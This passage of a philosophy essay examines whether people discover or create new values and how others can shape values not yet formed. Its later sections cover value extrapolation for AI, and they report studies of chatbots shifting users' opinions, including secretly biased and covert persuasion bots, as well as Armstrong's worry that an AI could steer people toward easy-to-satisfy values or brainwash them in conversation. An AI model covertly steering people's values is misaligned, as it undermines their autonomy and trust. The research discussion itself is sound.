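Katsafanas also observes that all of Callard's aspirants have someone to learn from, which matters more for novel situations. The music student can watch people who love music, and Callard could read and talk to classicists. Katsafanas finds no case in her book of someone who aspires to a value that nobody else holds. Callard also tends to write as if the value already exists and the aspirant has to find it. She says that Sheila, a contented single woman who starts dating, has a dim sense of a value "out there for her to discover".

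In 1954 Schwab had no mentor who could show him how a wise doctor treats a patient whose brain has died but whose heart is still beating. If values exist only once somebody holds them, he could not have been aspiring to one. A realist can answer that he might have been trying to grasp a value that nobody had yet recognised. But an aspirant needs a way to tell whether she is getting closer, and Callard's aspirants rely on mentors for this. Someone without a mentor who slowly grows comfortable with a new practice may have learned its value or just got used to it. Callard doesn't try to separate these cases, because she assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better.

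The difficulty is smaller when a new value resembles an old one. Ines had no model for a prison that erases memories, but she could have learned something from families who had to decide what to tell a relative about a forgotten past. Aspiration probably better explains how later people come to hold a new value than how the first person does.

### Creating a reason by committing to it

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) offers an account in which the value doesn't have to exist before the choice. Paul describes experiences that happen to people after they choose, while Chang is more interested in how people can change themselves by choosing.

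Chang begins with *given* reasons, which people have whether or not they will them. For example, a mother has a given reason to buy her daughter a toy if it would make the girl feel safe and happy. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and only her own well-being matters. Having a child would be better for her in some ways and worse in others, and neither life is better overall. But the two lives aren't equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one, such as the help of a part-time nanny, would make it the better life, but such an improvement may well not do that. Chang calls such options *on a par*.

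Ruth's choice between the keys and the cameras passes the same test. If the company raises the keys' privacy score from 5 to 5.1, the keys are the better choice when privacy has a weight above about 0.495, instead of 0.5. Her old preference required only a weight above 1/3, so choosing either is still consistent with it, even after the improvement. We don't need parity to explain this, because Ruth's lack of a definite weight is enough. On either explanation, her reasons don't settle which one to choose.

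When given reasons run out, Chang thinks, a person can *commit* to something about one of the options. If the woman commits to forming a bond with a child, she puts her will behind it, and this makes the bond a new reason for her to become a parent. She now has more reason to have a child than to remain childless, which she didn't have before. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, compares this to inventing a word. A philosophy teacher who wants a word for papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful can decide that "glig" will mean that. Similarly, a woman whose boyfriend is in hospital might leave his full bedpan to the nurses, but once she has committed to him, she may see the full bedpan as a reason to empty it herself.

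People can't create any reason they like by committing to a choice. Given reasons come first, so if parenthood would make a woman suicidal, she can't make it the right choice by committing to it. Many choices create no reasons. Another woman might *drift* into having a child because all her friends are having them, or *plump* for it at random.

A commitment can be as small as preferring chocolate mousse to a fruit cup on one evening. Such a commitment need not give anyone a standard to use in other cases. But someone who commits to Harry's interests in general acquires a standard that covers even needs of his she has never imagined.

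Chang's account suits personal choices better than questions about how to treat other people. Ines could commit to defending prisoners' right to know what happened to them, and so gain a reason to spend her career on it. But the governor's commitment to keeping order would give the prisoner no reason to endure a night of agony.

### Whether anyone can break such a commitment

If people can create a reason by willing it, they can presumably abolish it by ceasing to will it. Chang accepts this but denies that it makes commitments easy to leave. A woman who falls out of love with her partner may still have the reasons that led her to commit in the first place. He has probably also come to rely on her, which gives her further reasons to treat him well. Chang gives alimony as an example. A teenager devoted to Harry Potter, however, can stop whenever she likes, and Chang thinks this is as it should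 be.

Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, takes the objection further. A reason can bind someone only if she could fail to act on it. Suppose a woman commits to a career in philosophy and then chooses to leave. If her choice cancels the commitment, she hasn't acted against it, and it never bound her to anything. Other people's expectations may explain why she is at fault for disappointing others, but not why she would be at fault for going against her own commitment.

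Schaab's remedy is that people who commit hold themselves accountable, much as someone who receives a promise can hold the other person to it. Releasing themselves from a commitment is then different from breaking it. Chang's view may already allow for this difference, since she thinks commitments can persist while people aren't thinking about them. For example, a father who misses his daughter's concert to watch football, and is ashamed of it, is still committed to her.

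Neither account prevents the father from releasing himself from his commitment just before the match. The commitment therefore gives him little protection against temptation, which is a problem if commitments are supposed to keep a life stable. It is less of a problem for the claim that people create values, because someone can hold a value now even if they could drop it later, and people also drop values they discovered.

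### What the views disagree about

None of these philosophers needs to say that the man who learned about the deep-sea animal acquired a new value. Callard would call it self-cultivation if he then gave up a habit that hurt such animals. They differ about cases that a person's old values leave open:

| View and case | Has what she values changed? | Has what is valuable changed? | Could her new stance be wrong? |
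|---|---|---|---|
| Realist, on Ines condemning the drug | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humean constructivist, on the same case | Yes | Yes, from her standpoint | Not if she is coherent and knows the facts |
| Thomson, if a goodness-fixing kind covers the case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Callard, on the student who learns to love music | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| Chang, on the woman who commits to parenthood | Yes | Yes, for her | Not if the options were on a par |

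People who disagree about whether values are discovered or created can all agree that a person who forms a new value has changed her values, even if she kept every stance she had before. Their dispute is about what is valuable, so we can decide whether extending one's values can change them without resolving it.

Whether a new value is discovered or created affects how we judge the past. Suppose the prison had used the drug for ten years before Ines condemned it. A realist can say that the guards wronged prisoners throughout, even if nobody then held a value that counted against the drug. A Humean can say this from Ines's present standpoint, but perhaps not from the guards' standpoint at the time. The reasons Chang describes begin when a person makes a commitment. If a woman commits to parenthood at forty, she did not overlook the resulting reason at thirty, because she did not yet have it.

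Other disputes are only about how to describe the same facts. Chang insists that the will itself creates the new reason. Someone else could say that a standing principle already gives people a reason to pursue whatever they commit to once their given reasons have run out. The commitment would then *trigger* a reason, just as punching someone triggers a reason to make amends, without changing what is valuable. Chang rejects such principles because she thinks they would let people give themselves any reason they liked. But this one includes her own restriction that given reasons must run out first, so it allows no more reasons than her theory does. Chang also argues, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, that such principles can't explain how the will gives people a special freedom over their reasons. That may be so, but the woman would have reason to do the same things on either account.

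Callard and Chang also seem to disagree about when a person changes. Thomason explains in *Aspiration* that Callard treats the decision to have a child as one step in a long process, which begins when people imagine being parents and spend time with children. Chang thinks the commitment itself changes the person. Both could be right about the same mother, who might commit to parenthood one evening and take years to learn what is good about it. They would differ if she never came to feel the bond she had committed to. Callard would have to say that she had not yet acquired the value, while Chang could say that she had created a reason that evening and would keep it as long as she stayed committed.

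## Predicting and steering values that have not yet formed

The woman who commits to parenthood forms her new value herself, but sometimes people have to make decisions that depend on values someone else has not yet formed. Parents choose a school for a child who has no view yet on what education is for. A council that plans streets for driverless cars has to guess what residents will come to object to. If the child's or residents' current values and the facts already determine what they will think, we could in principle work it out. If not, there may be no answer to work out, and our own actions may affect what they come to value.

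Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed this problem most, because a very capable machine might put people in situations that nobody has considered. To do what people want there, the machine would have to predict stances they do not yet have.

### What Fred would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where many people's wishes under these conditions agreed.

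Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people, when in fact he hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

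In both examples Fred already has a value that gives the answer. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of a good AI to look like. Fred would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky admits that answering them would take years of education, and that versions of Fred whose lives went differently would probably write different AIs. Still, some of Fred's present wishes apply, much as opposition to pain covers a deep-sea animal no one has discovered. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips.

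Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust a prediction. *Spread* is high when a person could end up wanting several different things. *Muddle* is high when their wishes contradict one another. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. When these are high, the machine should require much more agreement to cause something than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the machine should wait and leave their options open.

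That is a sensible way to treat a gap in someone's values, but people can't always wait. A doctor, for example, must either leave a patient's ventilator running or switch it off.

### Whether there is one answer to predict

*Value Extrapolation*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, lists convergence between different people's values as a possible advantage of extrapolating them. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubts that even one person's values would lead to a single result. He cites a 1950 survey of Americans. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least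 37% of people would have answered the question about commun​ists differently depending on the order.

Armstrong supposes that some of these people had firm views about press freedom or national security, but that most were loosely attached to both, and the first question brought one of those values to mind. He expects the same to happen with political issues that nobody can name yet. A new issue often fits several of a person's moral principles, and which one they apply may depend on their mood or their friends. If others then attack their position, they may defend it until it becomes part of who they are.

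Yudkowsky could reply that the survey recorded quick answers, whereas he wants to know what people would think after long reflection. Someone who reflected on both questions might well conclude that the two governments should treat journalists alike. But that person could support admitting both groups or refusing both, and the question they heard first might still affect which they chose. Ines was in a similar position when two principles fitted all her firm judgments.

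Armstrong adds that if people's future values depend on accidents, whoever controls the accidents can control the values. A machine instructed to satisfy our future values could steer us towards values that are easy to satisfy. But if nothing is allowed to influence how the gaps in our values are filled, they stay unfilled, and the machine has no basis for deciding what to do. Someone therefore has to choose how to fill them, and Armstrong thinks no such choice is neutral. For example, he asks whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. He replies, "do you want it to?", and points out that people will probably decide this while sober.

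In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong contrasted cases like this with a car in a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car. In an online discussion, he described his aim as having an AI construct reasonable extensions of human values rather than find the idealised values people supposedly have. Constructing extensions is a more accurate description of what a machine could do for Ines. However, both of her principles are reasonable extensions, so the machine's designers would still have to choose between them or let her choose.

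### Agreement for now and agreement for good

Philosophers usually treat reflective equilibrium as temporary. Ines can bring her judgments and principles into agreement, then lose that agreement when she thinks of another punishment. Some writers on AI, including Yudkowsky, use the term for a final state that would survive every argument she could hear. A temporary equilibrium may be enough to decide what to do next week, but anyone who wants to act on her eventual values needs the final one. She may have several possible final states, or none if she keeps cycling through the same few positions as she reconsiders old arguments.

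Even a final equilibrium might be bad. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong points out that reflection ends when a person no longer wants to change anything. She judges whether she has reached that point using only her final values, not the ones she started with. Mistakes can also end the process too early. Someone trying to reconcile preserving cultures with individual freedom will find it much easier if she drops one of the two, and she is unlikely to return to the one she dropped.

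One commenter suggests a rule that reflection may not make a person's morality less complex, and Armstrong says he has proposed something similar. The rule would stop someone from dropping a value for convenience. But another commenter observes that a person who applies different rules to people of different races would also simplify his morality by treating everyone alike, and the rule would count against this improvement.

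Other commenters doubt that values have an end point. If people's values are partly adaptations to their surroundings, they will keep changing as long as the surroundings do. It would then make more sense to ask how we want our values to change than where they will end up.

### How scattered values become systematic

We might still be able to predict the general direction of someone's reflection. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a common pattern in which people come to see several of their old values as special cases of one simpler and broader value. For example, someone who has worried separately about rivers, forests and rare birds may come to think of herself as an environmentalist.

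Ngo thinks that people trade off simplicity against *conservatism*, meaning keeping the values and goals they already have. Utilitarians, who think that only welfare matters in itself, strongly favour simplicity. They start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, and their theory gives clear answers where those intuitions are vague, but it also commits them to conclusions that most people reject. A man who values honesty for its own sake might adopt utilitarianism to settle unclear cases, then decide that honesty is only a means to welfare and begin to lie whenever it is useful, even in cases where he had clearly thought lying was wrong.

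A commenter asks why a woman who cares about three things would start caring instead about a fourth that explains all of them. She could use the fourth as a shortcut and check occasionally that it still served the other three. Ngo replies that values like her original three are often too poorly defined to leave as they are. She may not know what to do when they conflict, or what counts as lying, and she can use a broader value to decide.

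His reply helps explain why a new situation might start this process. But people can also fill a gap by adding an exception. Another commenter compares moral rules with chess players' rules, which gain detail and exceptions as the players improve. Ngo also describes an opposite process, *value concretization*, in which someone who cared about friendship in general comes to care mainly about particular friends.

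To predict Ines's view of the drug, we would therefore have to know how much simplicity matters to her. If it matters a lot, she will probably adopt the simpler of her two principles and condemn the drug. People seem to differ in this, and most never try to systematize their taste in food. Anyone who builds a machine to extrapolate values also has to choose a weight for simplicity, as Beisbart and colleagues did in their model of reflective equilibrium. With a different weight, the machine could predict different values for the same person.

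### Three ways to come to love jazz

If a person's values can develop in several directions, other people can influence which direction they take. Ammann argues that some ways of changing a person's values are legitimate and others aren't. She judges the process rather than the new values, because when someone's values change, so do the standards by which they would judge the result.

Ammann gives the example of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and gradually comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion on jazz until a video site keeps recommending clips about it, and a few weeks later is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he directed it himself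 and could have stopped or altered course at any point. The cult largely took this ability away from Elsa. Finley's case is in between, since nobody forced them to watch, but the company designed its recommendations mainly to make money, and such sites can be addictive.

One commenter tests this idea with harder cases. An iron rod through the skull can change someone's personality, and nobody would call the change legitimate. Antidepressants also act directly on the brain, but depressed people take them voluntarily. Suppose a patient chooses to take a drug without knowing it will give him schizophrenia. Or suppose a man can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer, and each pill makes him more willing to take the next. If he signs an agreement now to stop himself later, his future self may object that the agreement keeps him from directing his own life.

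Another commenter compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might want such a change both beforehand and after long reflection, yet be unable to correct its course. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. She thinks the alternative is more dangerous, and she doubts that we can appeal to what someone would want after ideal reflection, because a person may have several possible idealized selves. Her argument is a good reason for caution about the button, but a weaker one about the bridge, because the person agrees to the crossing in advance.

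### The harm in keeping values fixed

Ammann argues that blocking legitimate changes to people's values is also a harm, because people have an interest in shaping their own lives. She borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is good, and so should protect their ability to change their minds.

Ammann is especially worried about what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value collapse*. When people replace a rich value with a simple measure, they begin to notice only what the measure records. A school that judges pupils by their grades may stop noticing whether they are curious. In her hiring example, a human reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm needs someone different from the person it advertised for. A machine that ranks applications by the firm's existing criteria would pass over that candidate, and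 the firm would never learn that it needed someone different.

Another of her characters, George, asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant chooses only what fits the values he already has, he may never come to value anything new. The assistant's prediction would then seem accurate partly because George had never tried anything that could prove it wrong. So a machine can steer people's values even when its designers only want it to respect those values.

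### Directing a change without a stance to start from

Daniel had an inkling that jazz was worth the effort, and a friend who loved it. Someone facing a new kind of situation may have neither. If so, they can't direct themselves towards a particular value, because they have no stance that favours one over another.

People can still direct how their values form. Most want accurate information, time to think, a chance to hear the other side and the freedom to stop, and they can want these things without knowing which view they will end up with. Elsa's cult clearly doesn't meet these conditions. Finley's video site might if it explained why it recommended each clip and made recommendations easy to turn off.

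But being free to stop is little help to someone who no longer sees a reason to. Once Elsa loves jazz and the cult, she may be content to stay even if she is free to leave. We could ask instead whether she would have agreed to the process beforehand, if she had understood it. Armstrong raises a problem with this test too in *New circumstances, new values?* (2017). Almost everyone thinks a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with is harmless, and most people object to brainwashing, but an AI might be able to brainwash people through such a conversation. People approve of these conversations partly because they assume nobody can do this, so agreeing to one would not show that they accepted the risk.

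A person can also keep full control of the process while somebody else determines the result. Suppose the prison's governor arranges for all the villagers to meet the prisoner at breakfast, when he is cheerful, and never at night. The governor tells them no lies, and they may ask questions, come back after dark or change their minds at any time, but most of them go home thinking that the drug is mild. They would have had just as much control if they had met the prisoner at breakfast by chance. The governor's plan is objectionable because he used a gap in their values for his own purposes without telling them. Ammann touches on this when she counts the video site's commercial motives against it, but freedom from this kind of exploitation is a separate condition from self-direction, and adding it to her criterion matters most where people have no stance of their own.

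With that addition, the criterion can rule out some ways of forming a value, but it can't identify which value a person ought to form, and Ammann doesn't claim that it can.

### What chatbots do to people's opinions

Researchers have begun to measure how much a conversation with an AI system can influence people's views, but few of their experiments concern questions on which participants had no view beforehand. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closest. The researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale before and after using a chatbot to learn more. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to lean left or right.

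On topics that conservatives usually favour, the conservative chatbot, compared with a neutral one, multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger conservative shift by about 2.7. The results were the same when Fisher and colleagues looked only at people with no prior knowledge of the topics. On topics that liberals usually favour, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties to the left. About 54% of people given a biased chatbot recognised the bias. The researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them, but the groups were too small to rule this out.

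Other evidence on whether people are easier to influence on unfamiliar questions is mixed. Smithsonian magazine reports on experiments in which chatbots moved American voters by two to four points on the 2024 presidential candidates, but by 10 to 14 points on legalising psychedelics. Yet chatbots also moved Canadian and Polish voters by about ten points on candidates in their national elections, who were almost certainly familiar to them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the same research, adds that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

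These changes of opinion need not be changes in values. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be persuasive. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who changes her mind because of a false claim may still have the same values.

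Moral dilemmas are a better test, because they state the relevant facts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, participants discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from the best overall outcome, and judged them again. Afterwards, the group with the rule-based chatbot leaned towards rules 0.90 standard deviations more than the other group, which leaned towards outcomes 0.98 standard deviations more. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

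Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered a verdict without adopting a standard they would apply elsewhere. But in a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the chatbots also influenced people's views on social and political policies, which suggests that some participants had adopted a more general standard.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also found effects after two weeks, but their evidence is weaker. Their chatbot argued for leniency when a participant had rated an act as very immoral, and for strictness when the rating was low. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time anyway, which could explain the effects. The researchers report that a further analysis excluded this explanation, but they had only 53 participants.

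In all these experiments, researchers made sure the conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied what happens when they don't. The study gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

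Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected few people to have settled opinions about it. The chatbot never raised the subject with 40% of the people it was supposed to influence, and usually mentioned it only briefly to the rest. People near the middle of the scale were no easier to influence covertly than those with stronger views, though someone in the middle may have thought about the issue and be torn.

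This is reassuring about hidden persuasion on subjects that people seldom raise, but less so about novel situations, because people facing something new have a good reason to ask about it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 80% of participants began by asking the chatbot what the unfamiliar topic was.

People may be better able to direct how their values form if they know what a chatbot has been instructed to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British political issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive. Some participants read beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and saw its exact instructions. On all 60 issues, the chatbot had less effect on these participants, by an estimated two points or more. A simple label made little difference.

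Someone who has read such instructions can look for the arguments that the chatbot will leave out, even if she has no stance yet. But disclosure helps only when the steering is intentional. Nobody had told the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment to take a side, but its answers shifted the views of people who had asked it only to explain.
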